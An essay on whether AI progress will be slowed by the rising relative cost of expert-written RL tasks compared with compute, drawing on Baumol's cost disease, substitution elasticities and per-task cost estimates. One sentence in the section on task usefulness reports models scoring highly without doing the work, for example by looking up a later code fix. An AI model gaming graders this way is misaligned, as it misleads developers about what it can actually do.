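# Expert labor and computing power: why AI capability bought with each scales differently

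## What experts and computing power each contribute to an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set through training. To get a better model, developers spend heavily on compute and expert labor. Compute is the processing that chips do to train and run models, and also the money spent on it. Expert labor is paid work by programmers, doctors, mathematicians and other skilled people who write, solve or grade training material.

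Computing has become much cheaper over the decades, but an hour of a doctor's time has not. The cost of AI progress may therefore follow a different curve when it relies on expert labor than when it relies on chips. Some expect expert labor to slow progress, others expect it to remain an affordable complement to computing, and others expect the problem to disappear because models will write their own training data. Judging between these views requires knowing how developers make a model and whom they pay to help.

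### How developers make a model

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, lists four stages of training a large language model. He dates pretraining to about 2020 and both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to about 2022, and he says reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards was added in 2025.

In pretraining, a model goes through an enormous quantity of text, predicting each next token. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Most of the people who wrote the text did so for other reasons, so the developer spends mostly on chips at this stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes the resulting model as one that "knows a great deal and can do almost nothing with it on command".

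Post-training follows this first long pass and uses chosen examples, human judgments or scored tasks. At this stage developers begin to pay people for content. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors also ranked several model answers to the same prompt, across about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. GPT-3 then answered another 31,000 prompts that no human had labeled. The reward model scored these answers, and training adjusted GPT-3's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

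*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that fine-tuning on written answers took about 0.1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and that the stage using human comparisons took about 0.2 percent. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. These raters came from the same pool as the people who had supplied the data, but Ouyang and colleagues found that raters who had supplied no data had much the same preferences. InstructGPT showed little or no improvement on public language benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that the contractors' work changed how the model used its knowledge far more than it added to that knowledge.

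Reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers has since taken up a much larger share of the computing. According to Karpathy, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, this stage yielded so much capability per dollar that laboratories used compute on it that they had meant for pretraining. Models in 2025 stayed about the same size but were trained with much longer RL runs.

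At this stage, a model learns by attempting RL tasks many times. An RL task is a problem with an automatic or rubric-based score. It consists of a prompt and a grader, which is the test, program or model that scores an attempt. Many tasks also need an RL environment, the software setting in which the model acts. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research institute Epoch AI, give examples. In one, the environment is a code repository with a bug, and the grader runs the repository's tests to check the model's fix. In another, the environment is a copy of Airbnb's website, and the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. A copy of Excel may serve hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often serves just one. Most mathematics problems need no environment.

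### One RL task, from prompt to weight update

The largest American laboratories publish little about their RL training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a good deal, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls its method the de facto reference for RL-based reasoning. A mathematics question in the training that DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes goes through these steps:

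1. Someone writes the question. This costs human hours, once.
2. Someone supplies the correct answer, which a simple matching program will use as the grader. This too costs human hours, once.
3. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long. This costs chip hours, and it costs them again every time the question comes round.
4. The matching program gives each attempt a 1 if its final answer agrees with the reference and a 0 if it does not. This takes some ordinary processing and no human time.
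5. The training program compares the 16 attempts with each other. Each attempt's credit is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
6. The program adjusts the weights so that attempts with positive credit become more likely and those with negative credit less likely. It limits how far one update can go and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. This costs chip hours.

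Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt earns a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, or all 16 succeed, every attempt has the same score and there is nothing to learn from the comparison. (DeepSeek added a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, which the example leaves out.)

At each training step, DeepSeek's model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which came to about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. During that run, its score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. The company lists about 80,000 reasoning tasks in its reinforcement learning data, most of them in mathematics, science and programming. Because a task is written once and can be attempted many times, the human effort in it is a fixed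 cost, while computing is a cost per attempt. As far as outsiders can tell, a task now often costs hundreds of dollars or more to commission, and the laboratory then spends a sum of the same order on computing for it.

DeepSeek itself probably used few hours of human labor, but that understates how much human work its model relied on. Its math problems came from exams and competitions, so teachers and contest organizers had already done the work. For some programming problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, DeepSeek could not get the official test cases, so it had an older model draft new ones. It then ran these tests on programs that contestants had submitted, and kept only the tests that accepted programs known to be correct and caught programs known to be wrong.

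It did use annotators for qualities a matching program cannot judge, such as readability. A version trained with RL alone, without human examples, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, annotators rewrote samples of its reasoning in a natural conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and people checked the output.

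Automatic matching also works only for some tasks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its RL data because their correctness is hard to determine. For a legal memo or a treatment plan, an expert can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer meets, and a judge model then checks the answer against it. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge receives the question, the answer and one criterion, and predicts whether the answer meets it. Rubrics therefore require more human work at the start and add chip hours each time an answer is graded.

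Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, because, as *What Broke & Why* stresses, RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Once the success rate nears 70 percent, a laboratory may drop the task and look for harder ones. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the work, such as looking up the fix in a later version of the code, and task builders revise their tasks many times to prevent this.

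### From street signs to legal work

Paid annotation is older than language models. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) describes annotators tagging pedestrians, trucks and stop signs in camera images for self-driving cars. Such work takes patience but little schooling. By 2020, OpenAI was paying contractors to judge text, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), on its summarization models, thanks many of them by name. OpenAI used 40 contractors for InstructGPT in 2022. After ChatGPT came out late that year, critics attacked OpenAI because Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour for labeling that helped make the chatbot less toxic.

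By August 2024, Goldman reported, companies were paying doctors, lawyers, scientists and people with doctorates to label data. One startup founder told her that middle-school-level data had been good enough a couple of years earlier, but that his field had since moved through high-school and college level to expert level. Firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which mainly sold human-labeled data, now also sell RL environments, and the job has changed as a result. According to Barber and Denain, knowledge of the field and a sense of what current models can and cannot do matter more for writing good tasks than training in machine learning. Their interviewees found recruiting experts easier than managing them and controlling quality.

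The rule about success rates suggests why developers kept turning to more qualified people. A model learns nothing from a task once all its attempts succeed, and laboratories may drop the task well before then, so a better model needs harder tasks. Somebody has to know the right answers to those tasks, and fewer people do as the tasks get harder.

### The Baumol effect

The worry about expert labor is based on an idea from the economics of the performing arts. In *Performing Arts*, William Baumol and William Bowen (1966) examined why orchestras, theaters and opera companies were always short of money. Their explanation began with the fact that live performance leaves little room for saving labor, because the performer's labor is what is being sold. A 45-minute Schubert quartet takes four players a total of three hours of work, and nobody has managed to reduce that figure much, they observe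 in a passage reprinted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*. Meanwhile, output per hour in the American economy had been growing by roughly 2 percent a year.

If workers at a car factory produce 2 percent more per hour, the factory can pay them 2 percent more without raising the cost of a car. A string quartet has to offer a similar raise, or its violinists will eventually find other work. Because the quartet's output per hour hasn't grown, the whole raise adds to the cost of the concert. Economists call this the Baumol effect, the rise in the relative cost of work whose productivity stays the same while productivity elsewhere grows.

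*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) models the argument with two sectors that pay the same wage. The stagnant sector, illustrated by a half-hour horn quintet, always produces *a* units per worker, while the progressive sector produces *b*·e^(*rt*), where *r* is its rate of productivity growth and *t* is time. Each sector's cost per unit is the wage divided by output per worker, so the ratio of stagnant to progressive cost is (*b*/*a*)·e^(*rt*). At 2 percent growth, the ratio doubles about every 35 years. If chips are the progressive sector, with a hypothetical growth rate of 30 percent, it doubles in a little over two years. Because the wage cancels out of the ratio, an expert's work becomes more expensive relative to computing even if the expert never gets a raise.

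The outcome depends on how buyers respond. If they keep splitting their spending between the two products in the same proportions, the stagnant product's share of output shrinks toward zero and growth elsewhere continues. If they buy the two products in a fixed ratio, more and more workers must move into the stagnant sector, and total growth falls toward zero. Its rate is *r*/(1 + *K*·e^(*rt*)), where *K* is the initial number of stagnant-sector workers per progressive-sector worker. With *K* at 0.1 and *r* at 2 percent, growth falls from about 1.8 percent a year to about 1.15 percent over a century, while the stagnant sector grows from 9 percent of the workforce to 42 percent.

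*Baumol's Cost Disease in Times of Rising Income Inequality* (2022) finds strong evidence that services keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods, but it also cites Baumol's view that a growing economy can afford to spend a rising share of its income on them. He also noted that mass media had greatly raised productivity by offering a close substitute for live concerts. An RL task is somewhat like a recording, since a person writes it once and a model can attempt it thousands of times. But recordings have a similar problem. New Music USA points out that as studio equipment gets cheaper, musicians' fees make up a larger share of the cost of making a record.

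In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods that exploit more computation, namely search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this to the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation", so his argument depends on computation continuing to get cheaper relative to expert labor.

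### Price, quantity, spending and capability

People often confuse price, quantity, spending and capability when they compare experts and chips. Price is the cost of one unit of an input, such as an hour of a tax lawyer's time or a given number of chip operations. Quantity is the number of units the developer uses, and spending is price times quantity. Capability is what the model can do afterwards, which spending doesn't measure.

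Expert labor can become more expensive relative to compute without taking a larger share of spending. In an invented example, a developer buys 1,000 RL tasks at $1,000 each and spends $10 million on compute. A year later, a task still costs $1,000, but the price of compute has halved. The developer buys 5,000 tasks and ten times as much compute, so spending on tasks rises from $1 million to $5 million and spending on compute rises from $10 million to $50 million. Experts have become twice as expensive relative to compute, but their cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to them, is still 9 percent. Neither relative price nor cost share can be inferred from the other alone.

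Spending is even more loosely tied to capability. InstructGPT's contractors produced a large gain in user preference with a fraction of a percent of the original model's training compute. DeepSeek's run improved on AIME by using more compute on existing tasks. Neither case shows how much capability a dollar buys. Expert labor and compute may also depend on each other, since Barber and Denain warn that RL compute risks being wasted without varied, well-made tasks.

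Prices can also mislead, because what developers buy keeps changing. One company in Goldman's article was building an AI trainer for dementia caregivers, and its labeling costs rose 40 percent in a year because it needed gerontologists and veteran caregivers. That company switched to a scarcer kind of worker, as the industry did when it moved from Kenyan annotators on $2 an hour to lawyers. Baumol's effect, by contrast, concerns the same hour of the same kind of work, which costs more each year relative to everything that machines have made cheaper.

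## The case that dependence on experts slows progress

The pessimistic case about expert labor applies Baumol's argument about concerts to AI. Each improvement in a model takes some compute and some expert hours, and only the compute gets cheaper, so the cost of further improvement eventually becomes mostly the cost of experts and stops falling. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang (2023), a journalist and an AI researcher, made this argument in an essay on the limits of AI-driven growth: "Insofar as AI development requires human input, humans will constrain productivity." They cited a report in *The Verge* about an engineer who had bought examples of Socratic dialogue for up to $300 each.

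Reinforcement learning strengthens the argument, because a laboratory has to keep replacing the tasks its model has mastered with harder ones. If several laboratories want the same few specialists to write these tasks, they will also bid up the specialists' pay.

### A worked example

Suppose a fixed gain in capability, such as a set number of points on a test, costs a developer $80 of compute and $20 of expert labor. Suppose also that compute gets 30 percent cheaper every year and wages rise 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but a 30 percent fall is slow by historical standards. The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, put the average fall in the cost of a standard computation at 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2012.

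Suppose also that the recipe is fixed, so that every gain takes the same number of chip operations and expert hours as the last one. After one year the compute costs $56 and the labor $21, for a total of $77, down 23 percent. The total falls to $39 after five years and to a low of near $34 after about eight, then starts to rise. At year ten the gain costs about $35, and 94 percent of that is labor.

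The fall in total cost slows down because each year's change is an average of the two price changes, weighted by each input's share of the cost. At the start, compute makes up 80 percent of the cost, so its falling price dominates. That share shrinks every year as compute gets cheaper. By year ten it is only about 6 percent, so another 30 percent off the price of chips cuts total cost by less than 2 percent, while the experts' raise adds more than 4 percent.

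A developer with the same budget every year could buy almost three times as many gains in year eight as at the start, and slightly fewer each year after that. Even free chips wouldn't help much, because the developer would still have to pay for the $20 of labor, plus a decade of raises. In a similar example from Ramani and Wang, AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, and the economy only doubles in size. That is almost exactly the result if the economy needs writing and construction in fixed proportions and the two start out costing the same.

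Now suppose the developer can replace labor with computing power, and does so just enough to keep labor at 20 percent of the cost. Each year's total is then 0.7^0.8 × 1.05^0.2, or about 0.76, times the previous year's. The cost falls by about 24 percent a year indefinitely and reaches about $6 at year ten.

This seemingly modest change in the assumptions has large implications for how training works. At year ten, the developer would use a little more than twice as much compute per gain as at the start, but only 4 percent as many expert hours. The extra compute would have to replace the other 96 percent of the hours that doctors, mathematicians and programmers used to put in.

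### Why the elasticity of substitution decides the outcome

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a developer who wants the same result at the lowest cost will raise the ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. At σ = 0, the ratio does not change. At σ = 1, the change in quantities offsets the change in prices, so each input's share of total cost stays constant. Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

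Economists usually write the cost of a gain with a constant elasticity as

*C* = *C*₀ · [(1 − *s*)·*p*^(1−σ) + *s*·*w*^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here *C*₀ is today's cost, *s* is labor's cost share today, and *p* and *w* are the price of compute and the wage, each divided by its value today. In the example *C*₀ is $100, *s* is 0.2, *p* is 0.7^*t* and *w* is 1.05^*t* after *t* years. The formula breaks down at σ = 1, where the cost becomes *C*₀·*p*^(1−*s*)·*w*^*s*. The ratio of labor spending to compute spending is

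[*s*/(1 − *s*)] · (*w*/*p*)^(1−σ)

The wage rises 50 percent a year relative to the price of compute, since 1.05 divided by 0.7 is 1.5. The ratio of labor spending to compute spending grows each year by a factor of 1.5 raised to the power 1 − σ. With a fixed recipe (σ = 0), the ratio grows 50 percent a year. At σ = 0.5 it grows about 22 percent a year, and at σ = 1 it doesn't grow. Above 1 the exponent is negative, so labor shrinks as a share of cost even though experts keep getting more expensive.

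| Elasticity (σ) | Cost at year ten | Labor's share at year ten | What happens to the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35 | 94% | Low of $34 around year eight, then rises |
| 0.2 | $26 | 86% | Low of $26 around year ten, then rises |
| 0.5 | $15 | 65% | Low of about $12 around year 17, then rises |
| 1 | $6 | 20% | Falls 24% a year without end |
| 2 | $3.50 | Under 1% | Falls close to 30% a year without end |

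For any σ below 1, the cost eventually stops falling and rises with wages. The timing and the minimum cost vary widely.

The first few years look much the same whatever the elasticity is. The cost falls 23 percent in year one with a fixed recipe and 24 percent with constant shares, and after three years the two costs are $51 and $44. So a laboratory that sees the cost of progress falling quickly today can't conclude that experts will never hold it back. A rising labor share would be a much earlier warning. With the fixed recipe, it goes from 20 percent to 46 percent in three years, while the total cost is still falling by about 17 percent a year.

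### Estimates of the elasticity

There appears to be no published estimate of the elasticity between expert-written training data and compute. The closest evidence comes from a dispute about the researchers who design AI models and the compute they use for experiments.

In that dispute, the feared bottleneck is compute. If AI systems learn to do researchers' thinking, laboratories will have an enormous supply of research labor, but they may not be able to make progress without a matching increase in experiments. The mathematics is the same as in the example, with the two inputs swapped. When σ is below 1, whichever input grows more slowly limits how much the other can contribute.

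Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they estimated headcount, average wage, research compute and chip rental prices, then checked how the ratio of compute to staff changed when wages rose relative to chip prices. Across 27 company-years, they got a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which suggests that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

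Whitfill and Wu also measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, since researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best current ones, and those models keep growing. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions.

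The flip depends on whether computing power is priced per chip operation or per near-frontier experiment. Wages took a shrinking share of spending over the period. Chip operations got much cheaper relative to wages, so if researchers work with chip operations, companies must have substituted computing power for labor. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because models got much bigger. If researchers work with experiments, companies spent a growing share of their money on the input whose relative price was rising, which is what happens with complements.

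I don't think either estimate is strong evidence, and Whitfill and Wu also advise caution. They had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements, if compute prices are calculated differently. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every check they ran.

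Other researchers assume a value for the elasticity of substitution. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses an elasticity of 1 between compute and scientists, and notes that if scientists are harder to replace than that, the best plan might involve spending more on them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the tasks in AI research as complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. In that model, better AI shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do.

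These estimates cover salaried research staff, whose work is quite different from writing a rubric for a legal memo, but the question of units matters for expert data too. The worked example assumes that each gain needs a fixed number of chip operations. If each new gain instead takes a bigger model, or many more attempts at every task, the compute cost per gain may fall slowly or even grow, despite cheaper chips. Labor's share would then rise more slowly than in the example, or not at all.

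The elasticity for expert data seems likely to be low in the short run. A laboratory can have its model make more attempts at the tasks it already has, as DeepSeek did, but that stops working once the model solves nearly all of them. The model also learns nothing from more attempts at a problem that nobody can grade. Over several years developers can change their methods, so the elasticity is probably higher, but it's hard to say by how much.

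### The same argument in growth theory

Economists had worked out most of this argument for the economy as a whole before laboratories began buying expert-written tasks on a large scale. The best-known version is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017). They model production as many tasks, with machines doing a fraction β and people doing the rest. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of all the others. They conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

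In their model two forces pull on labor's share of income. With *K* for the quantity of machines and *L* for the quantity of labor, the ratio of machine income to labor income is

[β/(1 − β) · (*K*/*L*)^(σ−1)]^(1/σ)

Machines' share of income rises as they take over more tasks, which raises β. With σ below 1, their share falls as machines become more plentiful relative to workers (a higher *K*/*L*), because the price of what they make falls faster than the quantity sold rises. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines do half the tasks. If the number of machines per worker doubles, automation has to reach about 59 percent of tasks to keep the shares of machines and workers unchanged.

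In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so people eventually do almost none of them. Labor still ends up with about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive, while everything else is nearly free.

Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. If machines take over some research tasks but automation then stops, ideas arrive faster for a while, but in their main case the long-run growth rate doesn't change. It rises only if automation continues, because a fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. By this reasoning, an AI laboratory that automated the grading of RL tasks would get a one-time saving. To keep costs falling, it would have to keep automating more of the experts' work.

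They offer computing itself as a cautionary example. The fastest machine in 2016 did roughly 10^11 times as many operations per second as the one at Bletchley Park in 1943, yet economic growth has not accelerated. They assume complements because, with σ above 1, ordinary investment in machines would be enough to produce explosive growth even without further automation, which has not happened. This is decent evidence about whole economies but much weaker evidence about a laboratory, where one kind of training data might well replace another.

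Nordhaus finds the same two possible outcomes when he looks at computing. If information and everything else are good substitutes, growth accelerates. In his simulation with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25 and machines improving by 10 percent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. If they are poor substitutes, improvements in information technology eventually stop mattering to the economy, because inputs like labor and energy limit growth. He ran seven tests for acceleration on American data, and five were negative. The other two were positive, but a simple extrapolation put the takeoff at least about a century away.

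His data also show that goods don't always lose their share of spending when they get cheaper. From 1929 to 2012, American consumers tended to spend a rising share of their money on goods whose relative prices had risen, which suggests that σ was below 1. But as the relative price of computers fell by about 10 percent a year over roughly a decade, their share of consumption rose from about 2.0 to 2.6 percent, which fits a σ of about 1.25. The elasticity depends on what buyers are choosing between, so it would be a mistake to apply the economy-wide number to training data.

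Recent forecasts that use this framework put the payoff from AI decades away. An early version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimated that automation would make American output only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19 percent higher by 2060. A later version still describes the acceleration as remarkably slow. Jones and Tonetti attribute this to the remaining tasks being done by people, who improve slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) says that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of these weak links. Tyler Cowen (2025) gives an example from drug research in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. If AI produces ten times as many good drug ideas, the rate at which regulators approve drugs becomes the limit.

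Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts that weak links matter in principle but predicts growth of at least 30 percent, because it expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does. According to the post, Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.2 and assume that machines take over tasks at about 2 percent a year. A forecaster could keep that elasticity, change the rate of automation, and get a very different forecast. Similarly, even if chips can't replace an hour of an expert's work on data, the number of expert hours needed for a given gain in AI capability can change.

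### Does cost disease rule out large gains?

In *Beware arguments from cost disease*, Coey (2025) thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from this. He starts from Baumol's case of an economy that makes only houses and code, in a fixed ratio. Programmers get steadily more productive and builders don't, so nearly everyone ends up in construction and growth falls to zero.

Coey then assumes that people can substitute some code for houses. GDP growth can still fall to zero, because statisticians weight each sector's growth by its share of spending, and code's share shrinks toward zero. But people may be far better off, with all the code they could want at almost no cost. He compares this to artificial light, which improved people's lives enormously but barely showed up in measured growth. He therefore argues that a slowdown in GDP growth is consistent with a radical transformation of the economy.

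He is right that a limit on the gains doesn't have to be tight. In the AI example, if compute became free and wages stayed at today's level, a gain would by the formula still cost $20 with a fixed recipe, $4 at σ = 0.5, and far less than a cent at σ = 0.9. These are all minimum costs, but the last is too low for any developer to notice. Anyone who says that dependence on experts will slow progress needs to show either that σ is well below 1 or that the slowdown will come soon enough to matter.

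Coey's main point, however, doesn't carry over to AI training. He compares GDP growth with how well off people are, and the two can diverge. For a developer who wants a better model there is no such gap, because the argument is directly about the cost of the next gain. If that cost stops falling, progress on a given budget stops speeding up. Cheap chips help the developer only if they make the model better. Coey's essay is also about goods that people consume, and he explicitly leaves aside intermediate goods and bottlenecks in production, the categories that compute and expert labor fall into.

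Another of his objections does apply here, and I think it is the better one. Substitutability isn't fixed, because people invent substitutes when it is profitable, as they did with recorded music. In a follow-up, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), he criticizes Jones and Tonetti for assuming that new ideas improve all tasks in the same way, when companies would have good reason to aim their research at the bottleneck. He also suggests adding "digital workers" to such models, a kind of labor that grows with investment instead of population.

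That incentive becomes strong in the worked example. At the start, halving the expert hours needed for a gain cuts its cost by 10 percent, and halving the price of compute cuts it by 40 percent. By year ten with a fixed recipe, halving the hours cuts the cost by 47 percent, and halving the price of compute cuts it by 3 percent. A laboratory in that position would assign many of its best people to getting more out of each expert hour.

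They wouldn't have to succeed completely. Suppose chips can't replace experts at all, but better tools and methods cut the hours needed per gain by 20 percent a year. Labor cost per gain then falls by 16 percent a year even with the raises, and the total at year ten is just under $6, slightly less than in the case with constant shares. But the tasks are getting harder, and if each gain needed 10 percent more expert hours every year, the cost would stop falling in less than five years, at about $54.

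## The case that expert work stays a small, affordable complement to computing

AI progress can continue without experts getting cheaper, as long as laboratories can afford more expert work each year. Several people who build or study RL tasks expect spending on experts to rise along with compute budgets without becoming a serious burden. In the earlier worked example, cheaper chips shrank the compute bill for each gain until labor made up nearly all of the cost. But if longer attempts at harder tasks use up the savings from cheaper chips, the compute bill doesn't shrink, and expert work stays affordable relative to it.

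### The Mechanize calculation

Mechanize is a startup that builds RL tasks and sells them to AI laboratories. Its founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much compute a laboratory would soon spend on a single task:

1. An attempt at a frontier task would run to about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of output from xAI's Grok 4 model, one attempt costs $7.50.
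2. A model makes 64 attempts at each task during a training run, which costs $480.
3. Laboratories use the same task in several research and production runs. Five uses bring the total to $2,400.

They were already seeing 100,000 tokens per attempt in August 2025. At that length, the same arithmetic gives $480 over five runs, which is close to their estimate of about $500 for that time.

They then argued that a laboratory should spend a comparable amount on the task itself. Data and compute are complementary, in their view, so a developer who badly underspends on one wastes most of the money spent on the other. Putting $2,400 of compute into a $100 task would make little sense. They predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and that spending per task on data and on compute would rise in proportion. The work would move to full-time specialists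 who spend months on one field, and away from low-paid contractors and programs that churn out task variants automatically. (Barber and Denain's interviewees later reported prices of mostly $200 to $2,000.)

This conclusion suits a company that sells carefully made tasks, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice. But anyone can check the arithmetic, so the company's financial interest matters more in the essay's inference from compute costs to what a task is worth.

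### Checking the numbers

Erdil and colleagues use the list price because a laboratory that trains on its chips cannot sell that computing to customers. The list price is the right cost only if customers would have bought the extra tokens at that price. Otherwise the cost is what the laboratory pays for the chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* examines a company that earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on compute to run its models. At that ratio, the $2,400 becomes $1,600. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* and the comments below it, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) suggests list prices could easily be three times what companies pay, which would reduce the figure to $800.

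The calculation also prices every token as output. Providers charge less for tokens a model reads than for those it writes, and an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, rereads the record of its work at each step. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that reading accounted for most of the cost, even with discounts for repeated text. Multiplying the transcript's length by the output price therefore overstates the cost of text the model only read and omits the cost of rereading.

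Actual bills show roughly how these errors balance out. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), AI agents wrote programs to control robots. With Anthropic's Opus 5 at a high-effort setting, 62 sessions cost $292, or $4.71 each, although the average session read about 3.1 million tokens and wrote 55,000. Across the seven settings, the average cost per session ranged from $0.59 with DeepSeek V4 to $7.07 with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol used 2.33 million tokens per episode, and 1,000 episodes plus the learning beforehand cost $1,911 at list prices, or less than $2 per episode. None of this was RL training, but $7.50 per attempt looks like the top of the range for agent work in 2026. At $2 to $5 per attempt, a task would use $640 to $1,600 of compute over five runs.

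The figure of 64 attempts per task is about right, though for a slightly different reason than Erdil and colleagues give. They cite DeepSeek-R1, whose published recipe had 16 attempts per question at each training step, but questions were used in more than one step. If DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts were spread evenly over its roughly 80,000 tasks, each task got about 66. Barber and Denain's interviewees also mentioned 64 or 128 attempts.

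It is less clear whether laboratories should make that many attempts. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed RL budget, using open models with 4 to 14 billion weights. Two runs with the same model and compute differed by 14 percentage points in success rate because they divided the data budget differently. Adding environments helped most, then adding tasks, and adding attempts at existing tasks helped least in all 21 settings. At the largest budget, a mix that favored variety reached 51 percent, against 43 percent for one that put nearly everything into extra attempts.

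This is good experimental evidence that compute is wasted without enough varied data. It offers little evidence about expensive tasks, because He and colleagues used synthetic ones that cost about 20 cents each, in environments that cost about $4. In their recommended recipe, the number of tasks grows only about 1.9-fold, and environments 2.2-fold, when compute grows tenfold. If prices held steady, spending on experts would grow much more slowly than spending on compute. But these growth rates are hard to reconcile with their cost formula, which uses a fixed price per unit, because quantities that all grow more slowly than the budget can't use it up. The ranking is more reliable, since it comes from direct comparisons.

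Erdil and colleagues call five uses per task a conservative assumption but give no evidence for it. Compute over a task's lifetime costs $480 if the task is used once and $4,800 if it is used ten times. How long a task stays useful depends on whether later models can still learn from it.

### If token prices fall faster than attempts lengthen

The last assumption is that transcripts get about five times longer every year, a trend Erdil and colleagues take from Epoch AI. They extend it by one year at a constant token price. Over a longer period the price matters just as much, because compute per task is tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts × uses. If attempts get five times longer while the price per token falls fivefold, compute per task doesn't change. Starting from $2,400:

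| Yearly fall in token price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 2-fold | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| 5-fold | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 10-fold | $1,200 | $600 |

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If spending on tasks should match spending on compute, the faster rate would cut the justified price of a task from $2,400 to $600 in two years, but experts' wages would not have fallen to match.

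That is probably too pessimistic for task sellers. Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of a fixed level of performance, but a laboratory usually trains its newest model, whose tokens may stay expensive. They also note that much recent progress on benchmarks came from using costlier models. The first row isn't realistic either. After one more year of fivefold growth, an attempt would be 2.5 million tokens long, but Epoch AI puts the limit for a single prompt at about a million tokens for both GPT-5.6 and Claude models. Longer attempts would need to compress or discard earlier work.

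### How much should a laboratory pay for a task?

Even if a compute figure is accurate, it doesn't follow that a laboratory should spend the same amount on the task. Suppose a task costs $100 and uses $2,400 of compute. Doubling the price of the task adds only 4 percent to the total, so it pays off if the better task makes the training even 5 percent more valuable. If the task already costs $2,400, doubling its price adds 50 percent. The argument for spending more on tasks is strong when they are very cheap and weakens as their price approaches the cost of compute. The laboratory should stop raising task spending when another dollar spent on tasks helps only as much as another dollar spent on compute. That happens at equal spending only if a 1 percent increase in either has the same effect, and there seems to be no published measurement of these effects.

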